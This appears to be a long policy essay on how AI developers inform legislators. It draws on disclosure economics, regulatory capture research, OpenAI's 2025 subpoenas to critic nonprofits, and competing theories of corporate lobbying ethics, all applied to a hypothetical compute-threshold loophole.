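*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a decision maker in this position may not need competing advisers, but only if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the advisers' preferences. For example, a legislator who has never heard of a test will not notice that its results are missing.

Silence is harder to interpret when the expert is an AI developer. The developer may not have run a test, possibly because it suspected what the result would be. It may also have a good reason to withhold results, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help the next attacker. Legislators therefore can't assume that silence means bad results, and a developer with bad results can look the same as one protecting sensitive information. An independent evaluator who sees the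 full results in confidence could tell the two apart. Even a genuine result can mislead if the company ran ten tests and showed only the best one, a problem that falls under the duty of candour.

### Advisers on opposite sides

When a lawmaker knows too little to be properly sceptical of an expert, the expert's opponents can supply some of the missing knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts found that the decision maker needs less expertise if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a developer and a safety group both know every test result, for example, the developer has reason to disclose the reassuring ones and the group the alarming ones, so the lawmaker sees both.

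Opposed advisers may also work harder. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers investigators whose reward depends on the decision and cannot depend directly on what they find. If a single investigator finds strong evidence for both sides, it may cancel out and lead to the same decision as no evidence. An investigator who has found evidence for one side then has little reason to look for evidence for the other. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, finds that partisan advisers also cost less to hire than impartial ones.

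These arguments depend on conditions that AI policy often doesn't meet. A safety group can dispute a developer's interpretation of a test, but it can't present results it has never seen. It also needs funding. In the theory, the decision maker pays both advocates, but a legislature hears from whoever can afford to take part. Rival developers have better information and plenty of money, and they can oppose each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the Illinois liability bill, SB 3444. But they can also share an interest in keeping certain facts private, such as how often their safeguards fail.

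In a model by the economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement, having more experts available, or more trustworthy ones, can sometimes leave a decision maker worse off. The decision maker pays to consult experts one at a time without knowing which are biased. This can happen because a biased expert has reason to imitate an unbiased one, so that the decision maker stops asking.

### The lawmaker's own staff

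A lawmaker can avoid some of these problems by learning about the risk independently, and in Crawford and Sobel's model even crude knowledge helps. Suppose legislative staff can find out only whether θ is above or below one half. The lawmaker then sets strictness at 0.25 or 0.75, and the expected error is 0.5²/12, or 0.021. That is lower than the lawmaker could achieve by relying on the developer's report when b = 0.1, and it stays the same even if the developer is much more biased.

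| What the lawmaker relies on | Expected squared error if b = 0.1 | Expected squared error if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The developer's word | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Staff who know only which half θ is in | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Staff and the developer's word | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Letting the developer set the rule | 0.010 | 0.160 |

The last row shows that if the bias is small, the lawmaker does best by letting the developer choose, because the rule will be only 0.1 too lax. (The calculation allows strictness below zero, which could mean an exemption from existing law.) But if b is 0.4, letting the developer choose is almost twice as bad as deciding with no information. A lawmaker who doesn't know b can avoid this risk by hiring staff instead.

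Congress used to have more help of this kind. Its Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, studied technical questions for members until Congress defunded it in 1995. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested frontier models itself, but it has relied on developers for voluntary access. Staff without access can still recognise a weak argument or ask for a missing test, but they cannot supply the test's result.

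Even a well-staffed agency still needs the industry's help. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned an average of more than 20 contractor studies for each of the toxic air pollution rules that Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) examined in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, but it still depended on companies for details of how their plants worked. One official said that without such help the agency would be working from textbooks and writing "ridiculous" rules.

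### When there is too much to read

So far, more information has helped the lawmaker as long as it was true, but reading it takes time. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes the flooding form of information capture, in which a regulated industry can gain control of a rule by supplying more material than others can process.

US administrative law encourages companies to submit as much information as they can. An agency has to consider every comment, with no legal limit on length or detail, and anyone who fails to raise a point in comments may lose the right to raise it in court. As the record grows, groups with little money stop taking part, and officials hear mainly from those who can keep up. Wagner calls the underlying problem "filter failure" because nobody has to sort or shorten what they submit.

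Wagner thinks this can happen even if nobody intends it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would not cover such cases, though the public could lose just as much. Her proposed remedies include closer judicial review of rules made with lopsided participation, appointed advocates for the missing side, and a chance for government experts to draft a rule before interest groups reach them.

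The air-pollution study by Wagner and colleagues examined 90 rules, nearly all of those the EPA had issued on toxic emissions from major industrial sources. Before publishing a proposal, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, including letters, calls and meetings. Its formal requests for information accounted for another 86 exchanges, while public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts.

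The imbalance continued after publication. Industry submitted 81% of the comments. Public interest groups submitted 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Of the significant changes the EPA then made, 83% weakened the rule, and the number of these changes rose with the number of industry comments.

These numbers are not enough to conclude that industry got its way against the public interest. The researchers couldn't measure how much each change mattered, their coders agreed poorly on some categories, and they assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. Some of the clauses may also have been unworkable before they were weakened. But six of the rules reached a final court judgment, and environmental groups won five of those cases, which suggests at least some rules were laxer than the law allowed.

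Time pressure may have made the agency more dependent on industry. Courts had imposed deadlines on 66 of the 90 rules, probably at the request of public interest groups, which then lacked the resources to work on what the rules said. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for writing three sets of AI rules could have a similar effect.

### What businesses cite in comments on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' public comments to AI regulators contained less technical evidence than other people's, the opposite of what one might expect if companies were flooding regulators through comments. The study covered 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, after excluding very short comments, mass mailings and supplementary attachments. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers used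 language models to extract the sources cited and checked the results against a sample that people had labelled.

The researchers then controlled for comment length and found that businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation but more than individuals.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Citations to own research | Share of those that were to preprints |
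|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 117 | 64% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 7 | 29% |
| Government | 2.15 | 27 | 19% |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 179 | 49% |
| University | 2.40 | 462 | 39% |
| Individual | 0.62 | not reported | not reported |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited legal sources about three times as often as the firms did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

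Preprints are papers that researchers post before other experts have reviewed them for a journal or conference. They made up 42% of all citations to research, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Businesses stood out only when they cited their own research, where 75 of 117 citations were to preprints. Tran and colleagues treat this as a lead for further study. AI researchers routinely publish this way, and a preprint may be sound. But when a company cites its own preprint to support its position, officials have no outside reviewer's judgment to rely on.

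By the paper's own counts, about 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own and 40% came from universities, which contradicts the stronger claim in its discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Only 38 of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all citations to commenters' own work of any kind.

These findings make it harder to argue that industry is capturing AI regulation through comments alone, but they don't rule out information capture. Wagner is concerned about the total volume of material, and holding length constant removes much of that volume from the comparison. Citations also leave out unpublished knowledge, which is where a developer has its advantage. A developer can describe an internal test without citing anything. Comments are only the public part of the process, and in the air-pollution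 study the greatest imbalance came before the comment period. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed any rule, and their business category is not limited to frontier developers.

Tran and colleagues interpret their results with two terms from Roger Pielke Jr.'s 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An "issue advocate" supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice. An "honest broker" sets out a wider range of options and evidence, and leaves the choice to the decision maker. The researchers describe businesses as advocates and civil society groups as brokers, because the civil society groups cited more of every kind of source. This goes further than the data support, since a group can cite fifty varied sources in support of a single policy, and the researchers did not record which policies each comment favoured.

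The distinction between an issue advocate and a neutral expert is more useful for judging what a developer claims to be. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a bill is an issue advocate, and lawmakers can allow for that if the company says so. They are likely to be misled if it presents itself as a neutral expert while leaving out the options it dislikes. A legislator could test a company's claim to neutrality by asking it to draft the best version of a rule it opposes, then showing the draft to the rule's supporters.

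### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Advisers who oppose a developer can correct it only if they have the resources to stay involved. In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and from its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode was then working on SB 53, California's transparency bill. The subpoenas covered all of Calvin's private communications about the bill, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

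OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston said OpenAI was in effect requesting a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

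OpenAI said the subpoenas concerned its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its restructuring and owns a rival developer, xAI. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. Kwon called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in litigation. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

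Some of the demands fit this explanation. A news report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15* says OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. The demand for communications about SB 53 is harder to explain, because the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission and governance. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great".

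OpenAI's intent is unclear from the public record. The subpoenas did not visibly deprive lawmakers of Encode's advice on SB 53, since the group kept working and the bill became law. Goldman reported that Encode told OpenAI it was not funded by Musk and would not hand over documents, and that it had heard nothing more by October. But Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Answering a broad subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a company then worth about half a trillion dollars can spare far more easily than a group of three. Even if OpenAI only meant to investigate Musk, other small groups could reasonably conclude that opposing a developer is expensive.

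OpenAI's question about funding was still fair. Milgrom and Roberts' results depend partly on the decision maker knowing what each adviser wants, and a legislator would want to know if a competitor were paying for a nonprofit's campaign. But the subpoenas would have given the answer to OpenAI, along with its critics' correspondence about a bill it wanted to change. A rule requiring everyone who lobbies on a bill to disclose their major funders would inform legislators directly and apply to OpenAI's allies as well as its critics.

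## Why a company might owe more than obedience to lobbying law

US federal law requires lobbyists to register and file reports, but it generally gives them wide latitude over whom they lobby and how, because Americans place so much value on the First Amendment, as Ostas explains in *The Law and Ethics of K Street* (2007). A company can therefore leave a legislature with a false belief without breaking any lobbying rule. Scholars disagree about whether this is wrong, and an invented case helps show where they differ.

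Suppose a state senator drafts a bill requiring safety tests and incident reports for every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The most capable models all exceed that figure, and she promises in her summary that the bill will cover the frontier. One developer has privately found a way to train models with a quarter of the usual computing power. Its next model would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations but will now need 8 × 10²⁵, so the bill will not apply to it. Yet the model will be more capable than any the bill covers, and early tests show that it is unusually good at finding security flaws.

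The company did not suggest the threshold and has said nothing false about it. The senator hasn't noticed the gap and has asked only for comments on the incident-reporting clause. Does the company have to warn her that models below the threshold may soon outperform those above it, given that it could do so without revealing its method?

### Pressing an interest within the law

The minimal view is that a company may press its interest by any lawful means. It owes most to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money as possible for the owners while following the basic rules of society. Lyon, in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility*, describes the underlying picture as a game, in which a firm tries to win under whatever rules the government sets. Applied to lobbying, the argument has three premises:

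1. People have a right to ask their government for the laws they want, and they keep that right when they act together through a company.
2. Managers work for a company's owners, so they should seek profitable laws just as they seek profitable customers.
3. Officials have the job of weighing what each side asks for, and if enough sides ask, they will usually weigh it well.

The First Amendment protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", and American courts have interpreted it generously. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to a publicity campaign that railways had paid for against the trucking industry, even though much of it was disguised as the work of independent groups. *Public Ethics and the Regulation of Corporate Political Activities* (Boucher, 2021) traces how companies gained other political rights over two centuries. An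 1809 ruling called a corporation "certainly not a citizen" but let it sue on behalf of its members, and in 2010 *Citizens United* protected companies' independent spending on elections.

But a legal right does not make every use of it morally acceptable. The railways' campaign was lawful but dishonest. The right also varies between countries. France abolished associations standing between the citizen and the state in 1791, the year the United States ratified its Bill of Rights. A defender of the minimal view can answer that the right has a moral purpose, because people will be afraid to petition if officials can punish them for bad motives. This is a good reason for the state not to punish petitioners for their motives, but other people can still criticize them.

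The comparison between competing for favourable laws and competing for customers is also doubtful. Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, borrows an example from the writer Daniel Finn. Suppose universities in the northern United States asked the college sports association to make every ice hockey team practise outdoors on natural ice, to restore the advantage they had before artificial rinks. Finn thinks they would clearly be wrong to ask, though there is nothing wrong with trying hard to win under the existing rules. Market competition benefits the public because the rules close off worse ways of making money, but nothing comparable controls competition over the rules themselves. A company can reply that its rivals will write the rules if it stays away, which is a reason to take part but not to take every advantage it can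 get.

The last premise fails if officials don't know what there is to weigh. Néron distinguishes two reasons for welcoming many lobbyists: they check one another's power, and they bring information. Neither helps the senator if only one company knows about the gap. The best defence of the company's silence is that nobody elected it to look after the public interest, so it should argue for its own interest and leave the rest to her. But she can only decide what to do about the gap if she knows about it, and telling her still leaves the decision to her.

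Under the minimal view, the company may comment on the reporting clause and say nothing about the threshold. It must not lie if the senator asks, because Friedman required businesses to compete "without deception or fraud".

### Justifying power in public

Political corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the theory that companies have public, quasi-political responsibilities and must justify their conduct in public deliberation. *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, focuses on companies that help provide public goods when governments can't or won't.

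Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, distinguish three reasons why people accept a company as legitimate: they benefit from it, take it for granted, or judge that it is doing the right thing. They argue that the first two are becoming less reliable as societies grow more diverse and national governments lose control over global business. Companies therefore increasingly need moral approval, which they can earn only by giving reasons in public and listening to the replies. Their 2007 paper, *Toward a political conception of corporate responsibility*, develops this idea using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that rules are valid if everyone they affect could agree to them in reasoned discussion.

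Irina Lock and Peter Seele extended the theory to lobbying in *Deliberative Lobbying* (2016). They were responding to researchers who wanted to exclude food and drink companies from making public health policy. Lock and Seele would let companies take part if their lobbying met standards of discourse, transparency and accountability. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Some companies make decisions of a kind that governments usually make.
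2. Anyone who makes such decisions should justify them in open discussion with the people they affect.
3. Lobbying extends this power, so companies should justify their lobbying in the same way.

Frontier developers both lobby the government and act in its place. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, so the companies that lobby over California's safety law also set much of the standard that it applies to them. Political CSR is about companies that act in the government's place, so one might otherwise object that it does not cover companies that ask the government to act. Lyon makes a similar distinction. Political CSR theorists count companies' role in running the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets voluntary standards for forestry, as public policymaking, but Lyon does not, because no government is involved.

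Critics also doubt that companies will deliberate honestly. *Talk Ain't Cheap* (Sabadoz and Singer, 2017) notes earlier complaints that the theory is too optimistic about the profit motive, and *Corporations as Political and Unpolitical Actors* (Fougère, 2011) warns that giving companies an institutional political role could have unwanted effects. But the reasons a company gives in public can be useful even when they are insincere, because other people can test them and quote them back to the company when it later argues the opposite.

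A company can usually publish its position and its main reasons without revealing trade secrets or security details, but few have done so. In *Mixing business with politics*, Favotto and Kollman studied social responsibility reports from 150 large German, British and American companies between the late 1990s and 2013. The companies wrote more about lobbying over time, but few named the specific policies they advocated.

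Under political CSR, the developer must publicly raise the problem with the threshold. It may still argue that the bill should exempt its model, as long as it gives reasons others can examine.

### Companies as advisers

In *Accountable to Whom?*, Moriarty and Hussain (2018) agree that companies should answer to the public, but think political CSR gives companies the wrong role. It treats a company as a "supervising authority" that can hold others to account, while they think it should be a "functionary" that others hold to account. They would remove companies from any policymaking role in political CSR. In slides on the same argument, they say companies should take part as "expert consultants, not as principals".

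1. In a democracy, only citizens and groups that represent them politically should decide on the rules.
2. Companies do not represent citizens politically.
3. Companies may nevertheless know things that the people making the decision need to know.

This argument concerns bodies such as the Forest Stewardship Council, in which companies can help make the final decision. It can also apply to legislatures. Companies have no vote there, but if a senator won't file an amendment until a company agrees to it, the company has a veto in practice. The argument for limiting the company's role is also stronger when the rule is a law. People can opt out of a voluntary standard, so it may need less democratic backing than a statute that the state enforces.

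Companies may not be unusual in representing nobody. The Midas Project, one of the critics that OpenAI subpoenaed, had a single employee. Moriarty and Hussain would admit only political nonprofits and other groups that meet their standards for representing people. In their slides, they ask whether members join by accepting a political view and whether the group responds to them. People generally take a job at Google or buy its shares for reasons other than politics. But by the same test, a watchdog without members is an adviser too.

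Even an adviser can have great power over a decision because it chooses what to mention, so the role has to come with duties. If a city hires an engineer to inspect one part of a bridge and the engineer notices a crack in another part, the engineer should report it even though the contract doesn't mention it. The developer is in a similar position when the senator asks it about incident reports. It must tell her about the threshold, but it should not make its help depend on her choosing a new figure that it likes.

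### Profiting from market failures

Moriarty and Hussain's argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't settle what a company may ask for. Political CSR theorists often say companies should seek the common good, but Néron objects that people in a diverse society disagree about what the common good is.

Corporate political responsibility is the demand that a company answer for its influence on politics as well as for its operations. Lyon divides it into three parts. A company should disclose its political activity, keep that activity consistent with its stated values and commitments, and support the systems that markets, society and life depend on. Lyon draws on the philosopher Joseph Heath to explain the third part.

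Heath's market failures approach starts from the reason societies let companies put profit first, which is that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. In real markets those conditions often fail. A factory may pollute its neighbours, a seller may hide a defect, or one company may dominate its market. Néron gives the example of olive oil, which few buyers can test. In 2006–07, a third of the European olive oil sold in Canada was adulterated. The sellers did wrong by profiting from what buyers couldn't see, though earning the same money by selling better oil would have been fine.

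1. Society lets companies put profit first because competition under the right conditions leads to efficient results.
2. When those conditions fail, companies can profit by making other people worse off, and they should not do so.
3. Lobbying to keep a market failure uncorrected is another way of profiting from it.

One of Heath's rules for business is not to lobby against regulations that correct market imperfections, according to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Néron applies the idea to the Global Climate Coalition, a group of mainly American companies that fought limits on greenhouse gases. Successful lobbying can do wider harm than one company's pollution because it can leave a whole industry free to pollute.

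To apply the test with invented figures, suppose that complying with the bill would cost the developer $20 million and prevent an expected $200 million of damage to people who have no dealings with the company. If the model stays exempt, the company saves $20 million and everyone else loses $200 million, so society is $180 million worse off. If compliance would prevent only $5 million of damage, the rule would cost more than it saved, and the company could fairly argue against it.

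In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue object to the foundation of Heath's theory, arguing that even perfectly competitive markets can allow significant harms, so efficiency is not enough to justify what companies do. Heath can answer that his theory covers only how companies should compete, and that other laws and moral duties still apply. This answer is reasonable, but it means his theory can't be the only source of a developer's duties.

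Endörfer and Larue also argue that in real markets the approach either requires too much or, if it abandons efficiency, too little. Néron reports that Heath himself considers its implications almost utopian by the standards of current business practice. Lobbying is one of the easier areas in which to follow the approach, because a company that cuts its pollution alone may lose customers to dirtier rivals, while a law it supports would bind those rivals too. The developer with the exempt model has a harder choice, since by speaking up it would give up an advantage over competitors that the bill already covers.

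It can also be hard to tell whether a rule corrects a market failure or adds a government failure. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, finds that this uncertainty leaves managers with wide discretion, and argues that they should seek democratic guidance in using it. A developer that sincerely thinks the bill's safety tests are useless can tell the senator so, but its doubts don't justify leaving her mistaken about which models the tests apply to.

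Néron concludes that companies have a positive duty to help regulators correct market failures in their own industry, at least as consultants and experts. The developer's model creates a clear case of market failure, because people who have never used it could suffer if someone uses it to break into a hospital or a bank. The developer must therefore tell the senator about the gap.

### Equal citizens

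Other critics of lobbying worry more about citizens' equality than about efficiency. Néron sets out their argument, although he prefers to build on Heath. Their argument draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought citizens of a democracy should be able to deliberate together, remain ultimately in charge, and have an equal opportunity to take part. John Rawls similarly held that people need a fair chance to influence elections whatever their economic position.

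1. Citizens should have roughly equal opportunities to influence the law.
2. A large company can turn the money, contacts and knowledge it gains in business into far more influence than a citizen has.
3. The people who run companies hold power for limited purposes, so they should restrain their use of it in politics.

The political theorists Abraham Singer and Amit Ron defend a version of the last premise. In *The Social Subcontract* (2023), they reject accounts of what democracy demands of business that rest on corporate citizenship or on managers' duties to investors. ECGI's *Business Ethics Is Inherently Political* (2026), a review of a lecture by Singer, retells a story from Richard J. Daley's time as mayor of Chicago. A mayor gives his son a city contract and explains that a father has a duty to help his son. Fathers do have such a duty, but a mayor may not use the city's power to fulfil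 it. Singer and Ron think business leaders also hold social offices, which come with democratic obligations.

Experts don't diminish other people's role in making technical laws if they share reasons that anyone can check, so the ideal of equal influence still allows a senator to listen more closely to an engineer than to someone who is guessing. Experts do diminish that role when they keep what they know secret. The political theorist Mark Warren defines corruption in a democracy as "duplicitous exclusion", in which people appear to have a say in a decision but don't really have one. Supporters and opponents of the senator's bill think they are arguing about whether to regulate the frontier, but one company knows that they aren't.

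Scholars also dispute how much influence companies can buy. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues argued in 2003 that Americans donate to campaigns mostly for the satisfaction of taking part. Néron accepts that if they are right, part of the egalitarian worry is misplaced. But the developer's advantage over the senator comes from what the developer knows, and would be just as large if nobody could donate.

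Restraint can also go too far, because if the developer stayed out of politics entirely, the senator would never hear about the gap. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, has argued that companies should respect the political process by staying out of it. Arnold (2025), in *The Democratic Case Against Corporate Activism*, concludes more narrowly that companies should generally avoid taking public stances on contested social and political issues. The egalitarian argument gives the developer a reason to limit its campaigning, but also to share facts that help others decide. On this view, it should warn the senator and give the bill's supporters and opponents the same information.

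### If the senator asks, or changes the threshold

Only the minimal view allows the developer to stay silent. The views would differ in other ways if the senator asked directly whether her bill would cover the company's next model, or if another senator discovered the gap and proposed a lower threshold, which the company does not want.

| View | If the senator asks about the next model | If another senator proposes a lower threshold |
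|---|---|---|
| Minimal view | May refuse to answer, but may not lie | May oppose it by any lawful means |
| Political CSR | Must answer, and explain itself publicly | May oppose it for published reasons |
| Companies as advisers | Must answer as fully as security allows | May describe the effects, but not bargain over the figure |
| Market failures approach | Must answer if outsiders could be harmed | May oppose it only if it would cost more than the harm it prevents |
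| Political equality | Must answer, and share the answer with other sides | May argue its case, but not use money or access to drown out others |

Once the senator asks, refusing to answer may reveal the gap, just as withholding test results can suggest that they are bad. Under the minimal view, the company therefore keeps its advantage only as long as nobody thinks to ask.

### Are frontier developers a special case?

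An AI developer may be the only one who can warn a senator about a loophole in a bill before the vote, because the senator can't look up how much computing power an unannounced model will need. That would give the developer a stronger duty to speak up, just as the only person who can see a swimmer drowning has a stronger duty to call for help than someone in a crowd of lifeguards. Few people think that a bakery has to report every loophole in a food law, but other people can find those loopholes.

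The possible harms are also unusually large. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers have. If a model could cause damage beyond that, rules that apply before any harm occurs become more important, and undermining them is worse. People disagree about how likely such disasters are. A developer is entitled to its own estimate, but it shouldn't withhold the evidence others need to make theirs.

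In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Meta and Nvidia did not sign. Lyon would ask whether a company's political activity matches its public statements. Anthropic wants the law to require outside testing, so it would be inconsistent if it kept quiet about a gap that let its own model avoid a test. Meta has made no such demand, so the same silence might not be inconsistent.

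However, a company should not be able to escape a duty by never mentioning danger. The duty to tell the senator rests mainly on what the developer knows and who could get hurt, and it applies to Meta as much as to Anthropic. A company that has issued warnings also owes an explanation if it later treats the same danger as unimportant.

Other industries share these features. Drug companies know more about their trials than anyone else, and their mistakes can kill many people. Lawmakers responded by making them submit trial data before they can sell a drug. Lawmakers have less power to demand evidence about unreleased AI models, so for now they depend more on what developers choose to tell them.

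### Shareholders and charters

An executive might answer that the company's money belongs to its shareholders, who did not invest so that managers could give away a competitive advantage. This is Friedman's most persuasive point, since managers who spend other people's money on their own causes don't pay for their own generosity. But hiring a manager doesn't give shareholders a right they lacked before. If it would be wrong for an owner to exploit the senator's mistake in person, it is also wrong to have an employee do it.

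The market failures approach is compatible with concern for shareholders. Rauterberg (2016), reviewing Heath's book, notes that Heath endorses much of the shareholder view but criticises how people apply it. Managers may pursue profit for the owners, but not by every method the law has failed to forbid. US courts generally give directors broad discretion over business decisions, so executives can rarely claim that the law forces them to stay silent.

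This excuse is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The directors can therefore warn the senator at some cost to profit and cite the charter as justification. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so a member of the public harmed by the exempt model could not enforce the charter.

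A mission can even make silence easier to justify. Directors who believe that humanity will be safer if their company leads the field might decide that any rule that slows it down is harmful, and could then hide the gap without feeling guilty. Their belief might be true, but the senator should have the chance to judge it, especially as the company would profit if she agreed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have no comparable charters, but they owe her the same warning.

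### Duties that several views support

Under all five views, the developer must not lie to the senator, and the decision about the threshold is hers. Friedman's followers think weighing interests is an official's job, while Moriarty and Hussain think companies have no democratic standing to do it. A developer that keeps her uninformed because of its own judgment of the public interest goes against both positions.

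Every view except the minimal one also supports a duty to volunteer information in cases like this. The developer knows that the bill won't do what its sponsor says it does, the sponsor doesn't know this, and the developer can warn her without revealing anything dangerous. The four arguments rest on different premises, so someone who rejects Habermas's theory of discussion or Heath's account of markets could still accept the duty. The duty doesn't require a developer to report every flaw in a bill, such as a clumsy definition that makes no difference, or to do the sponsor's research for her.

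Political CSR, the adviser model and the egalitarian view go further. All three support the company telling the senator what it stands to gain or lose from a change, and letting people outside her office see and challenge its advice.

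## Candour: misstatement, silence and saying different things in private

A developer can leave a legislator with a false belief without telling a lie. Suppose a company has run ten tests of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nine results were reassuring and one was alarming. Candour towards a legislator who is writing a rule about such models could mean any of three duties, in rising order of strength:

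1. Not to state falsehoods. The company must not claim that the model passed all ten tests.
2. Not to mislead by selection. If the company presents the nine good results as its testing record, it must also mention the bad one.
3. To volunteer adverse evidence. The company must tell her about the alarming result even if it has said nothing about testing and she hasn't asked.

Even Friedman's followers accept the duty not to lie. If lying is wrong, it is hard to defend misleading a legislator by choosing which test results to show her, because she ends up with the same false belief and writes the same bad rule as if the company had lied. She would need to know that the other tests existed to ask about them, so the company can't easily defend itself by saying that she could have asked.

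The duty to volunteer information is more controversial, since it requires a company to supply evidence for rules it may oppose. In June 2024 a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047. Political CSR and the adviser model support a stronger obligation on moral grounds. There is also a practical argument, which starts from what lawmakers can infer when a developer stays silent.

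### What silence hides

If lawmakers know that a developer has test results, they can treat its silence as a sign that the results are bad. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers still keep quiet about facts that would affect their company's share price because investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the mathematics for investors, and the same mathematics applies to AI law.

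Suppose an AI model's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Half the time the developer has evidence that proves the exact figure. Otherwise it has none, and cannot prove that it has none. It can withhold evidence but not fake it, unlike the adviser in the cheap-talk model, whose claims nobody can check. The lawmaker sets the rule's strictness equal to the risk they expect, and the developer wants the laxest rule it can get.

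If the lawmaker assumed that silent developers had no evidence, they would set strictness at 0.5 for those developers. Every developer with evidence of a higher risk would then keep quiet. The silent developers would include those with no evidence (half of all cases, with an average risk of 0.5) and those hiding evidence of higher risk (a quarter of all cases, with an average risk of 0.75). Their average risk would be 0.583, so the lawmaker would raise the strictness to match. A developer with a risk of 0.55 would then do better by showing its evidence.

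The adjustments stop at a threshold T, where a developer whose risk is exactly T gets the same rule whether it speaks or not. Developers hiding evidence then make up ½(1 − T) of all cases, and their average risk is (1 + T)/2. The strictness after silence must equal the average risk of everyone who is silent:

T = [½ × ½ + ½(1 − T) × (1 + T)/2] / [½ + ½(1 − T)]

This simplifies to T² − 4T + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is T = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The developer therefore stays silent whenever it knows the risk exceeds 0.586, and the lawmaker responds to silence with a strictness of 0.586. In the hidden cases, the risk is spread evenly between 0.586 and 1, so it averages 0.79.

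The lawmaker knows all this but can't fix it, because about 29% of silent developers are hiding something and the lawmaker doesn't know which ones. The rule is therefore too lax for those that are and too strict for those that have no evidence, whose average risk is only 0.5.

A known duty to report removes the problem if developers obey it, because silence then means that there is no evidence.

| | No duty to report | Known duty that developers obey |
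|---|---|---|
| Strictness after silence | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Average strictness for developers with evidence | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Silent developers who are hiding evidence | 29% | None |
| Lawmaker's expected squared error | 0.057 | 0.042 |

With the duty in place, the only remaining error comes from cases in which nobody has evidence. The lawmaker also has to know about the duty. Otherwise they would keep treating silence as suspicious, and developers with nothing to report would still face a rule that is too strict.

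Developers might not obey a duty to disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of complying even when disclosure is mandatory. In the example, a developer with the highest possible risk could cut the strictness it faces from 1 to 0.5 by hiding its evidence. If that were worth $100 million to the developer and it had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter it.

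The duty to report also weakens a developer's incentive to look for evidence. Without the duty, a developer that runs tests can publish good results and withhold bad ones, so it faces an average strictness of 0.414, compared with 0.586 if it doesn't test. With the duty, the average is 0.5 whether or not it tests, so any cost of testing is a reason not to test. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a requirement to test.

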